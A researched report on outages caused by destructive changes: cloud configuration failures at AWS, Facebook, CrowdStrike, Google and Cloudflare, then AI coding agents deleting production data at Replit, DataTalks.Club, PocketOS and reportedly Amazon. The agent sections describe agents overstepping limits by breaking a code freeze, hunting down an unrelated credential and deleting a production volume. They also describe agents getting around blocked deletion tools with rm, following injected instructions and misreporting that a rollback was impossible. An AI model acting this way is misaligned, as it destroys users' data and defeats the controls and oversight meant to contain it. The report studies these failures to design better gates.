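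Before starting on a plan, an Enactor checked that it was newer than the one last applied. It did this only once. Late on 19 October 2025, one Enactor was unusually slow and had to keep retrying its updates. The sequence that followed was:

1. The slow Enactor passed its check and began working through the names.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans.
3. A faster Enactor took one of the newest plans, applied it to every name, and started to clean up plans that were much older.
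4. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main name in Northern Virginia and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check had been correct when made but was now out of date.
5. The faster Enactor's clean-up found this old plan and deleted it, although it was now in use.

Deleting the plan removed every address for the name, so programs could no longer use it to find DynamoDB. It also left the records in an inconsistent state that no Enactor could repair. The failure began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers traced it to DNS by 12:38 a.m. and restored the records by 2:25 a.m., but the system for launching new virtual servers, which depended on DynamoDB, did not fully recover until 1:50 p.m.

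Deleting old plans was routine and usually safe. The clean-up used a plan's age to determine whether it was still needed, which worked as long as old plans were never active. Checking whether the plan was in use would have been a better test, but another Enactor could still activate the plan between the check and the deletion. A reliable clean-up therefore has to check and delete in one indivisible step.

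An approval gate has the same weakness whenever time passes between the check and the action. Suppose the check finds that a database has no users, and a person approves its deletion an hour later. The database may have users by then, so the harness would have to check again just before running the command.

Outdated information may also have misdirected a Microsoft job that switched off anonymous access to storage accounts on 2 February 2026. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history*, a data synchronisation problem in the job's targeting logic led it to include accounts that could not work without that access.

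### The delay before the damage

In each case, a person had earlier taken an action that a gate could have checked. The table lists that action, how long before the damage it happened, and the fact that would have revealed the danger.

| Incident | Earlier human action | Delay before the deletion | What would have exposed the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto University | Installing a revised script | Less than one run of the script | The script was still running |
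| Cloudflare | Merging the clean-up task | 15 days from the merge, 10 minutes from the release | The request returned every prefix |
| Zalando | Approving a configuration edit | Until the background job processed the file | The job would close every account |
| UniSuper | Leaving a field blank | About a year | The private cloud had a deletion date |
| Azure DevOps | Merging a large library upgrade | Until the job found an old enough snapshot | One call now deleted a server |
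| DynamoDB | Writing a check that ran only once | Not published; AWS calls the defect latent | A slow Enactor could act on an outdated check |

The delay matters for agents because a harness controls only the calls that pass through it. If an agent edits a clean-up script and a scheduler runs the script that night, the deletion doesn't pass through the harness. By then the session may have ended, and the user who could have said that the data was important may be asleep. The harness can intervene only at the edit, when nothing has gone wrong yet.

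Judging an edit is harder than judging a deletion command. Most edits to scripts and settings are harmless, so a gate that stopped all of them would mostly stop harmless ones. Reading the change closely might have caught Zalando's misspelling or Microsoft's wrong call. It would have been less useful for the blank field at Google, where the default was unknown, and for Kyoto's script, where the new text was fine, because spotting those problems required facts from outside the edit. A trial run would help only if it included the condition that set off the deletion, such as an old snapshot or a second Enactor running late.

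### Limits on the jobs themselves

Because the jobs ran without supervision, several of the organisations limited what a job could do. Cloudflare plans a circuit breaker, a monitor that halts changes when they happen too fast or too broadly. That suits Cloudflare's own incident, in which the task withdrew about 22 prefixes a minute for 50 minutes, and would probably have suited Zalando's too. It would have done little for UniSuper, where the system deleted a single private cloud, or Azure DevOps, where it deleted a single server. For these cases, the monitor would need to count what each deleted object contained, as it would for Atlassian's sites.

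Zalando now checks that required fields are present and shows reviewers a preview of what an edit would change in each account. It rolls changes out to test accounts before production. Before closing an account, it blocks the account's network traffic and disconnects its DNS records for a week, so that anyone still depending on it will complain. If the same typo got through again, this simulated deletion could still take the shop offline, but engineers could reverse it without rebuilding the records. Zalando also went back to doing some deletions manually, because a mistake in them could cost far more than the deletion would save, even though this takes longer.

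Kyoto University replaced the faulty part of its script with a method that does not delete anything, according to its *Notice of Resumption of Backups of the Supercomputer Systems*. Its backup also no longer copies deletions immediately and now keeps removed files for about a week. If the university had kept removed files that long before the incident, the four groups could probably have recovered their data, because staff discovered the loss within two days. A week would not always be enough, because a rule that deletes files by age is most likely to remove the ones people rarely open, and their loss could go unnoticed for longer.

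Google retired the tool with the blank field, corrected the deletion behaviour and reviewed every other private cloud of the same type for hidden end dates. The review was necessary because retiring the tool did not change the end dates it had already set. AWS switched off DynamoDB's Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the timing fault and add protection against applying a wrong plan.

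## Outages from changes that deleted nothing

In some of the largest outages of recent years, an engineer or a program changed a setting, a permission or a network connection, and systems around the world stopped working. These changes deleted no data, so a gate that blocked only deletions would have allowed them all, but they still count as destructive actions.

Most of these changes altered configuration, the settings and data that a program reads as it runs, rather than code. Companies often release new code slowly, a few machines at a time, but send out new configuration within minutes or seconds.

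### How many outages start with a configuration change

*Cloud Uptime Archive* (Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues, 2025) categorizes the causes of outages that Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud reported in 2020. Configuration errors were the leading cause overall, and by a wide margin among outages that affected several regions. Outages within one region also often came from overload, failing machines, network faults or maintenance.

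This finding covers only about half of the outages. The company gave no cause for 122 of them (46%), and the researchers left out nine more because the details were incomplete. That left about 136 of roughly 267 outages, a total implied by the researchers' percentages. If configuration errors caused two-thirds of those 136, for example, they would account for only about a third of all the outages. The researchers also had to leave out AWS because it gave a cause for just 2.1% of its events.

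Some of the same researchers later assembled a larger collection, but it does not settle the question. *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports* (Chu, Ilager and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,087 reports from AWS, Azure and Google Cloud, dating from 2016 to 2024. The researchers extracted causes only for the 127 Azure reports, because AWS and Google Cloud do not disclose detailed causes. The language models they tested chose the same category of cause as the human annotators in only 53% to 74% of cases, so an automated count of the whole collection would be unreliable.

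*Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) gives the most recent figures, from surveys by the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres. Organisations that had suffered major network outages were asked to name up to three common causes, and 41% of the 122 respondents chose failures of configuration or change management. Among 74 respondents with major outages of IT systems, 51% chose configuration or change management and 53% chose faults in software or firmware. The power supply was the leading cause of outages of data centres themselves. The samples are small, and the percentages count respondents rather than outages.

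Configuration is a loose category. Donnellan and colleagues list ten major outages from 2025 and attribute four at least partly to configuration, including the DynamoDB outage, in which a clean-up job deleted a plan that was in use. The studies support the claim that configuration changes are a leading cause of widespread outages, but they don't establish a precise share. Like postmortems, they also leave out changes that caused no trouble.

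### Facebook, October 2021

Facebook connects its data centres with its own worldwide fibre-optic network, called the backbone. When someone opens the app, the request goes to a small facility nearby, which fetches the data over the backbone from a larger data centre. Engineers often take part of the backbone offline to repair a cable, add capacity or update the routers that direct traffic.

On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, someone issued a command to assess the available capacity of Facebook's backbone network. The command took down every connection in the backbone and cut Facebook's data centres off from one another and from the internet, according to Facebook (2021). The company's tool for auditing such commands should have stopped this one, but a bug kept it from doing so.

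The audit tool was an approval gate, perhaps the closest precedent in public incident records for a gate on an AI agent's commands. The public knows little about how it failed. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, describes the command, tool and bug as uncertain. When asked about the tool, Facebook said it had nothing to add to its original post.

The tool may have wrongly classified the command as safe, classified it as dangerous but failed to halt it, or crashed before returning a result. A gate that misclassifies commands needs better rules or more information. If a gate can crash or fail to halt a command, the harness should run nothing until it receives explicit approval.

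In any of these cases, the fault could have gone unnoticed for a long time. Engineers presumably almost never issue a command that would disconnect the whole backbone, and a broken audit tool would have let harmless commands through just as a working one would. One way to find such a fault is to deliberately submit dangerous commands somewhere they can do no harm. Facebook's account does not mention whether anyone had tested the tool this way.

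Knowing the command's purpose would not have helped a reviewer either. An engineer maintaining the backbone has a good reason to check its capacity, and checking capacity sounds as if it changes nothing. The reviewer would have needed to know what the command did to the routers. Facebook has not explained how a command for assessing capacity could disconnect anything.

A second safeguard then made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller facilities also run the DNS servers that give out the addresses for names such as facebook.com. These facilities use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce the location of the DNS servers to other networks. If a DNS server cannot reach the data centres, it withdraws its announcement, because losing contact usually means that its own connection is unhealthy. That is sensible when one facility has a problem, but this time every facility lost contact at once, so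 they all withdrew their announcements. The DNS servers were still running, but nobody on the internet could find them.

The apps would probably have been useless anyway, since the data they needed was on the other side of the backbone. Losing DNS did more harm by hampering the repair, because many of the internal tools that engineers used to investigate outages also depended on it. They could not reach the data centres over the normal network, and the separate emergency network was down too. Data Center Dynamics reports that employees were also locked out of their offices and could not use the company's own security login.

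Facebook had to send engineers to the data centres. It had designed the buildings to be hard to enter and the routers to be hard to modify even with physical access, so setting up secure access took extra time. The engineers could then confirm the cause and restore the backbone. Facebook argues that the security is worth the slower recovery, because it protects the company every day and an outage like this should be rare.

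Engineers can normally reverse a change to a network connection within moments. This change was hard to reverse because it also cut off the engineers' access to the equipment. A gate on network commands therefore needs to check whether the operator could still reach the equipment afterwards, as well as what the command would disconnect.

Restoring service was also risky. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Facebook had practised for this in drills that took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, though never the entire backbone, and it brought the load back gradually without another widespread failure. The outage lasted about six hours according to 9to5Mac's *Facebook offers more details on Monday outage*, or seven according to Data Center Dynamics.

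### CrowdStrike, July 2024

Facebook's check failed because of a bug. The security company CrowdStrike approved a faulty file because its check used an incorrect description of the program that would read the file.

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor monitors computers for signs of attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. The sensor receives two kinds of update. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that new versions of the sensor's code went first to CrowdStrike's own machines, then to early adopters and finally to all customers, who could stay one or two versions behind. The other kind, Rapid Response Content, consisted of files describing suspicious behaviour to look for. CrowdStrike treated these files as configuration and released them without a staged rollout, so that the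 sensor could respond quickly to new threats.

The fault began in February 2024, when a new version of the sensor introduced a type of pattern defined with 21 fields. The sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm for months because every pattern of this type had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so the sensor never needed to look up the missing value. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) notes that the automated tests also used a wildcard there.

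At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more patterns. One of them specified something other than a wildcard in the 21st field. When the sensor tried to read the 21st value from a list of 20, it read memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

A program called the Content Validator checked the new patterns before release. Its check was based on the sensor supplying 21 values, as the definition specified, so the patterns passed. A careful person comparing the file with the definition would probably have approved it too. The fault would have appeared if CrowdStrike had loaded the file into a real sensor on a test machine. CrowdStrike had tested an early pattern of the same type this way, but for later ones it relied on that test, the validator and the success of earlier releases, none of which had used the 21st field.

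CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes after releasing it. By then, the update had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024). It disrupted airlines, banks, media companies and healthcare.

Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but did not repair the others. The sensor saves these files to disk and loads its kernel component while Windows is still starting. A computer with the bad file could therefore crash again before it could download a corrected one. About 99% of the usual number of Windows sensors were online again by 29 July, ten days later.

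### Google Cloud, June 2025

Google Cloud had a similar outage, in which a configuration change triggered a fault that had been dormant for weeks. Ventrata, an affected customer, reproduced Google's full report on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

Programs use Google Cloud by sending it requests, for example to store a file or start a server. A system called Service Control helps check that each request is authorised and within the customer's quota, or usage limit. Each region runs Service Control separately and has its own copy of the policies that set these quotas.

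On 29 May 2025, Google added code for a new kind of quota check and released it region by region. The code crashed if a policy had a blank field where it needed a value. The gradual release did not reveal this because the code ran only once someone added a policy that used it, and nobody did so during the release. Google says it would have caught the problem in testing if it had put the new check behind a feature flag, a switch for turning on a function in one place at a time.

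At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, someone made a small change to the data in a table, adding a quota policy with unintended blank fields. Google's quotas apply worldwide, so its systems copied the policy to every region within seconds. Service Control then read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again in all regions at the same time.

Google's engineers were investigating within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. The new code had an emergency off switch, but it wasn't ready to use until about 25 minutes into the incident, and applying it everywhere took until the 40-minute mark. The bad policy would already have reached every region even if the engineers had found the cause in one minute.

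Smaller regions then began to recover, but in larger ones such as us-central-1, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database holding the policies. Google had not programmed them to wait for random intervals before retrying, which would have spread out the load. Engineers had to limit restarts and send some traffic to other databases, and full recovery in us-central-1 took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. The outage also took down the system behind Google's public status page, so Google didn't post its first notice to customers until about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers' own monitoring had also failed because it ran on Google Cloud.

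Like an approval gate, Service Control checks requests before Google Cloud carries them out. A broken check at Google stopped harmless requests from all over the world, whereas the one at Facebook let a harmful command through. Google now plans to make Service Control "fail open", so that requests can still go through if one of its checks stops working.

This makes sense for quotas, because at worst some customers would probably exceed their limits for a while. It would be much riskier for authorisation checks, and Google does not specify which checks it means. A gate on an agent's commands involves the same choice. If it refuses everything when it breaks, work stops until someone repairs it, but if it allows everything, the agent could delete a database in the minutes before the repair.

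### Cloudflare, November 2025

At Google and CrowdStrike, the file or policy that set off the crash was faulty or unusual. The change behind Cloudflare's outage on 18 November 2025 was reasonable, but it affected a system the engineers had not meant to touch.

Cloudflare scores each request to its customers' websites for how likely it is to come from a bot. The model that calculates the score uses a file listing the request features it should consider. A database query produces a new version every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to every server in its network. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, argues that updating the file this quickly is essential because attackers change their tactics quickly.

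At 11:05 UTC, engineers began changing the database's permissions as part of an effort to make it more secure and reliable. Users already had implicit access to certain underlying tables, and the change made that access explicit. As a result, those tables also appeared when users listed the columns available to them. The query that produced the feature file listed columns without specifying a database. It had always returned one set of columns, but now it also returned duplicates from the underlying tables.

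The model normally used about 60 features, and the servers' software set aside memory for at most 200. The new file had more than 200, so the software crashed when it loaded the file. Prince says the file doubled in size, but these figures suggest that the number of features more than tripled. With the new file, servers running an older version of the software kept working but gave every visitor a score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots would have turned away many real people.

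A reviewer of the permission change would have seen users gaining explicit access to tables they could already use. The reviewer would have had to know that a query in the bot-detection system lacked a filter, and that a third piece of software had a limit of 200, to recognise the danger.

Cloudflare applied the permission change gradually across the database's machines, but this did not limit the damage because each file the query produced went immediately to the entire network. The query produced a bad file whenever it ran on an updated machine. When it ran on one that engineers had not yet updated, it produced a good file, and the network recovered.

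The gradual change also made the cause harder to find. Cloudflare's network kept failing and recovering, which is unusual for an internal error, so engineers suspected an attack. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, went down at the same time, adding to their suspicion. Engineers began investigating at 11:32 but did not focus on the feature file until 13:37. At 14:24 they stopped new files from being generated, and by 14:30 they had sent an older, working version to every server.

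Most traffic then returned to normal, but some services needed restarting. People who had been unable to log in to Cloudflare's control panel tried again and overwhelmed it for a time. Cloudflare restored the last services at 17:06. Prince calls the outage the company's worst since 2019.

### How a change spreads through a fleet

The damage from a faulty change depends on how many machines it reaches before someone stops it. Suppose a company has 10,000 servers, a bad file crashes each one immediately, and engineers need ten minutes to find the problem and halt the release. All 10,000 servers crash if they receive the file at once, but only 100 crash if the company releases it in batches of 100, half an hour apart.

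In the four incidents, the harm spread much faster than engineers could respond.

| Incident | How fast it spread | When engineers removed the cause | When service recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | "Very fast", with no figure published | After reaching the data centres in person | After about six or seven hours |
| CrowdStrike | To 8.5 million devices within 78 minutes | After 78 minutes, but only for devices without the file | About 99% of sensors by the tenth day |
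| Google Cloud | To every region within seconds | After 40 minutes | Up to 2 hours 40 minutes in the slowest region, longer for some products |
| Cloudflare | To every server with each new file | After about three hours | After more than five and a half hours |

Facebook's outage came from a single command that applied to the whole backbone at once, whereas the changes in the other incidents had to be copied from one machine to another. The effect was the same, because nobody could see the command fail on one connection before it took down the rest.

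Instant distribution did harm only when the file was faulty. Cloudflare had sent out a new feature file every five minutes without trouble, and CrowdStrike's earlier patterns had worked. But how widely a faulty file was distributed determined how many machines crashed. The same CrowdStrike file, loaded on a single spare computer, would have crashed one machine instead of millions.

A gate can also usually check a change's reach much more easily than it can find a fault. Each fault depended on details outside the change, such as a missing 21st value or a query in another system, and reviewers, tests and a validator had all missed the one at CrowdStrike. But Google knew that its policies were copied to every region within seconds, and Cloudflare knew that its feature file went to every server. A gate can therefore flag a change that will affect every machine before anyone can see the result,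 without analysing what the change does.

Asking a person to approve every such change would not work, however. Cloudflare's system produces up to 288 feature files a day, nearly all of them harmless, so an approver would be unlikely to spot the bad one. A person did change the database permissions that day, but that change appeared to have a limited reach. To determine its actual reach, a gate would have had to trace which systems used the database and where they sent their results.

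Rolling out a change gradually also has limits, since it helps only if the fault appears in the early stages and someone connects the symptoms with the change. Google released its faulty code region by region and saw nothing wrong because the code was not yet running. Cloudflare's engineers noticed the symptoms of their faulty change within half an hour but spent about two more hours looking for the cause elsewhere.

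Speed also has benefits, since a security company that takes a day to distribute a new pattern leaves its customers exposed for that day. CrowdStrike and Google still chose to send this kind of data out in stages after their outages. Prince's initial list of remedies for Cloudflare instead includes checking the company's own configuration files as strictly as data from outsiders, and adding more switches that turn off a feature everywhere. A switch can shorten an outage, but Google already had one and still needed 40 minutes to undo a change that had spread in seconds.

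## Destructive actions by AI agents

Most accounts of the older incidents come from the company responsible, after an investigation, while accounts of AI agents' mistakes more often come from the user who suffered the loss, in a bug report or a social media post. Three groups of researchers have collected reports of agents' mistakes, each with a different rule for what to count.

### Collections of agent failures

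*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 290 public reports, dating from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing files on their users' computers. About 70% came from GitHub, where users report bugs to a tool's developers. The researchers excluded cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action. Of the reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a flaw without showing that it had caused harm. An AI agent assigned most of the labels, using definitions the researchers had developed on the first 100 reports, and the researchers reviewed the agent's labels by hand.

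Of the 207 incidents and demonstrated attacks, 44% involved overwriting files, 39% deleting them, and 17% leaking passwords and other secrets. Some agents replaced working code with placeholders or cut files to zero bytes. Excluding the leaks, a gate that checked only for deletions would miss more than half of these cases.

Of the cases where the report made clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved a permanent loss, either total (23%) or partial (17%), and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. Users probably report a file they restored in a minute less often than one they lost for good, so the true share of permanent losses may be lower.

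The researchers looked for causes in the model, the harness and the user's review of the agent's actions, and often found more than one in the same report. The model contributed to 168 of the 290 reports, the harness to 218 and the user's review to 105. The harness may come first partly because this total includes the 83 flaws that had not hurt anyone, many of which were probably gaps in a harness's protections. The model's mistakes took several forms:

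| What the model did | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pursued the wrong goal | 76 | Deleted files that the user had asked it to archive |
| Went beyond the right scope | 50 | Deleted all of a project's code when told to delete only the files it had created |
| Used a tool incorrectly | 27 | Tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the user's home directory, which `~` stands for in the shell |
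| Ignored an instruction | 38 | Acknowledged a rule and then skipped the step of checking it |
| Lost an instruction | 28 | Continued without a rule that had dropped out of a long session |
| Followed an attacker's instruction | 21 | Leaked secrets after reading a web page with hidden commands |

In 80 of the 105 reports that involved the user's review, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the user saw a prompt that did not show what the command would do.

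*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) draws on 16,586 issues from the GitHub pages of 13 AI models and coding tools, including Claude Code. Three language models narrowed these to 789, and human annotators confirmed 547 as safety failures that occurred in ordinary use. The paper defines safety failures broadly, including insecure code and false claims of success. It rates 326 of the 547 failures high or critical in severity and reports data loss in 170.

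An issue could have several labels. In 134 issues, the agent destroyed data, code or system files without authorisation, and in 100 it got around an access control. In 89, labelled contextual forgetting, the agent lost track of the project's state or of limits set earlier in the session. More than 65% of the failures happened during bug fixing or setup and configuration, but this may only be because people mostly use agents for those jobs.

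The Agent Incident Registry covers more kinds of event. Kumar and colleagues reduced 602 candidates to 487 records by merging duplicates, and required a source and a supporting quotation for each. Most records describe attacks or exploitable weaknesses. Only 92 describe failures with no attacker, and 87 of those failures did real harm. That proportion is high partly because people seldom publish near misses.

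Even those 92 include failures of autonomous physical machines and cases in which a person acted on an AI's output. By the researchers' breakdown, a generative AI system took the action itself in 38 of them, 34 with real harm. The registry also provides little evidence about which gates work, since the sources for 390 of the 487 records do not report how any safeguard performed. The researchers disclose a conflict of interest, as their employer sells security products for agents.

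The collections probably overlap, so adding their totals would count some incidents twice. For example, Zhong and colleagues drew on GitHub issues about Claude Code, as did Al Hasan and Biswas.

Until recently, researchers paid little attention to accidental destructive actions by AI agents. Al Hasan and Biswas reviewed 185 papers on the safety of AI-written code and found none that covered unauthorised destructive operations. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, an example of a widely used kind of test in which an attacker hides instructions in the material an agent reads. All 1,054 of its cases involve an attacker, so an agent could pass every one and still delete a database by mistake.

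### Replit, July 2025

Replit lets people build and host software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneur community SaaStr, was using it to build an app. The app's database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software. According to SaaStr, Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so this one existed only as an instruction to the agent. Replit also used a single database for development and production, which Lemkin had not realised. When the agent's database queries returned nothing, it ran commands that destroyed the live data. SaaStr does not list the commands or explain why the queries returned nothing.

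The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, so he could not restore it. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and it worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The agent broke the freeze again on 20 July.

Lemkin's posts are a victim's account, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed their main claim. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), he wrote that an agent working in development had deleted production data and that this "should never be possible".

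SaaStr describes eleven warnings in capital letters as part of the code freeze, a detail that is often repeated but less certain. The Register reports that Lemkin mentioned them in a video about other errors, including a database of 4,000 fictional people, so the warnings may have concerned those errors instead.

Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones and adding a mode in which the agent can discuss plans but not change anything. SaaStr doubted that this mode would enforce a freeze. Separating the databases gives firmer protection because it does not depend on the agent following an instruction. Replit's agent now reads production data through a read-only copy.

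### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering online. On 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move a different website to AWS. He described the result in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, a post in his newsletter, alexeyondata.

Grigorev used Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud systems to match a written description. Terraform keeps a list of the systems it manages in a state file, and the command `terraform destroy` removes everything on that list. The deletion took several steps:

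1. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, Grigorev added the new website to the Terraform setup that already ran his course platform. Claude had advised him to keep them separate.
2. The state file was still on his old computer. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing systems and began to create them again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new systems and stopped it.
3. He told the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those, using AWS's own command-line program.
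4. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production systems. Grigorev did not notice.
5. The agent reported that it could not finish the job with the AWS program and would run `terraform destroy` instead. This seemed logical to Grigorev, since Terraform had created the duplicates, so he let it continue.

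The command deleted the course platform's database, network and servers, along with the database's automatic snapshots. The database held two and a half years of students' work. AWS found a snapshot that was not visible in Grigorev's account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

If the agent had run the same command before replacing the state file, it should have removed only the duplicates. The command's effect changed while its text stayed the same, as happens when a variable in a shell script loses its value. Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake created the duplicates, but the clean-up deleted production because the agent had since replaced the state file.

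Grigorev could have stopped the command but did not. The agent explained its method of deletion, which was reasonable, but did not list what the command would delete. Terraform can produce such a list before it removes anything, and the production database would have been on it. Grigorev blames himself for relying too much on the agent. He now reads each Terraform plan and runs the commands himself.

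### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and customers. It kept its data with Railway, a hosting company. In April 2026, an agent using the programming tool Cursor and Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 was doing routine work in PocketOS's staging environment. Jer Crane, the company's founder, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

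The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, the storage that holds a database's files. It needed a token, which works like a password for programs, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage domain names, but the token also gave access to everything else in the company's Railway account.

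The agent then sent Railway one request containing the `volumeDelete` operation and the volume's identifier. The request did not indicate whether the volume belonged to staging or production. It was the production volume, and the deletion took nine seconds. The backups that PocketOS could see disappeared with the volume.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms the request and the source of the token. Abdelwahab adds that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a program's deletion request took effect immediately. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee explained in that customer's support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), that the 48-hour window did not cover deletions by programs. Railway extended the window to such deletions only after the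 PocketOS incident.

When Crane published his account the next day, the newest backup he could use was three months old. Customers were arriving at rental companies to collect cars, and the companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct them from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, so reports of a permanent loss are out of date.

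Crane complains that every Railway token gives full access. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered narrower tokens, including ones limited to a single project or environment, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. These tokens apparently limit which systems a program can reach, but not what it can do to them. A token restricted to staging would have protected the production volume, but one restricted to the production project might not have, even if PocketOS had wanted it only for domain names.

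Sources also differ on the date. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page gives 24 April. Crane's account agrees, placing the deletion on a Friday and calling 23 April the day before. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is dated 27 April, which is probably when news coverage appeared.

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. This reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of the cause because a language model composes such an explanation after the event and can produce a plausible one whether or not it is true. The Replit agent also gave a plausible explanation of why a rollback was impossible, but it was wrong.

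The more useful part of the reply is a quoted rule that prohibited destructive Git commands unless the user explicitly asked for them. Read literally, the rule would not have covered the request to Railway, which was not a Git command.

### The dispute over Amazon's Kiro agent

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, a programming agent made by AWS, had been involved in a 13-hour interruption the previous December. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro change a system customers use to examine their AWS costs, and that the agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment".

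Amazon replied the next day that the cause was user error rather than AI. It said someone had misconfigured a role, which is a set of permissions. The company called the event extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions, and said no customer had contacted it about the interruption. The Decoder reports that the region was one of two in mainland China. Amazon did not mention the alleged deletion, which is the most important detail, in its statement.

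Both explanations could be true, since excessive permissions could have made the deletion possible and the agent could still have chosen it. Amazon argues that the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual action. That is true of the permissions, but an engineer with the same permissions might not have deleted the environment to solve the same problem. Amazon told the Financial Times it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but the report includes no figures to support this.

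The accounts differ less about the missing check. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected. The Financial Times reports that the engineers also did not need the second person's approval that is normally required. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

The newspaper's sources also described an earlier outage involving another Amazon AI tool. Amazon first said this incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, then said it was entirely false that a second event had affected AWS. Amazon has not published its internal postmortem of the December interruption, so outsiders cannot check either version.

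### Mistakes that people and scripts also make

| Incident | What the user wanted | What the agent did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | No changes during a freeze | Deleted the production database | A rollback restored the data |
| DataTalks.Club | Deletion of duplicate systems | Destroyed the production systems | AWS restored the data after 24 hours |
| PocketOS | Routine work in staging | Deleted the production volume and its visible backups | Railway recovered the data |
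| Kiro, according to the Financial Times | A fix for a problem | Deleted and recreated an environment | A 13-hour interruption |

Several of these mistakes resemble the older ones. The agents at Replit and PocketOS damaged production while working on something else, as automated tests had done at GitHub and DigitalOcean. At DataTalks.Club, a replaced file changed what a familiar command would delete, much as an edited default changed where the University of Cambridge restored its backup.

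Older incidents suggest that people and agents differ less in telling production from staging than Abdelwahab claims. Abdelwahab argues that a person knows the difference while an agent often does not, but the engineer at Cambridge knew it and still overwrote production during a practice recovery. People make this mistake when the system does not show them which environment they are about to change, and an agent that sees only a volume's identifier has the same problem.

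Fast deletions also happened before AI agents. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, but the engineer at GitLab deleted about 300 GB in a second or two.

At PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, the command that deleted the data also deleted the backups the customer could see, just as Kyoto University's synchronisation had copied its deletions to the second storage area. Both customers recovered their data because their hosting companies had another copy. The cases Zhong and colleagues collected happened on people's own computers, and most people have no hosting company keeping a copy of those files. The famous incidents may therefore make agents' deletions seem easier to reverse than they usually are.

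### Failures that are new with agents

In most of the older deletions, somebody wanted to delete something, and the command or job hit the wrong target or deleted too much. At PocketOS, nobody had asked for any deletion. The agent's request would have been safe if the user had asked to delete that volume, but the command, the token and the state of the system could all have been the same. A gate would therefore need the conversation to distinguish the two cases. At DataTalks.Club, the conversation would have been misleading, because Grigorev had asked for a deletion and then let the agent run the command, so a gate there needed the contents of the state file.

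The search for credentials is also new. A conventional script uses the credentials its programmer gave it, so an engineer can estimate its blast radius from its settings. DigitalOcean's tests, for example, reached production because the process already used production credentials. The PocketOS agent, however, used a token that nobody had given it for the task. If an agent can read the whole computer, its blast radius depends on every usable credential stored there, including those its users have forgotten.

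Al Hasan and Biswas describe a similar case without a deletion. An agent trying to fix a connection error searched a local file and sent production secrets to an outside company's logs.

The agent at PocketOS looked for the token to get past an error. A second attempt is usually useful, since it may be a harmless correction, but it can also be much broader than the action that failed. At DataTalks.Club, an agent that was deleting individual duplicates ran into difficulty and switched to a command that deleted everything on a list.

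Agents sometimes work around the controls meant to block destructive actions. Zhong and colleagues found cases in which a harness blocked its deletion tool and the agent used `rm` instead. People work around restrictions too, but an agent may do so within seconds and without recognising that the restriction was deliberate.

Agents can also lose instructions when the harness shortens a long session, as happened in 28 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. To the user, this looks like the 38 reports of ignored instructions, but it needs a different remedy. A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but it still couldn't follow those the harness had removed. Scripts don't have this problem because they keep their rules unless a programmer deletes them.

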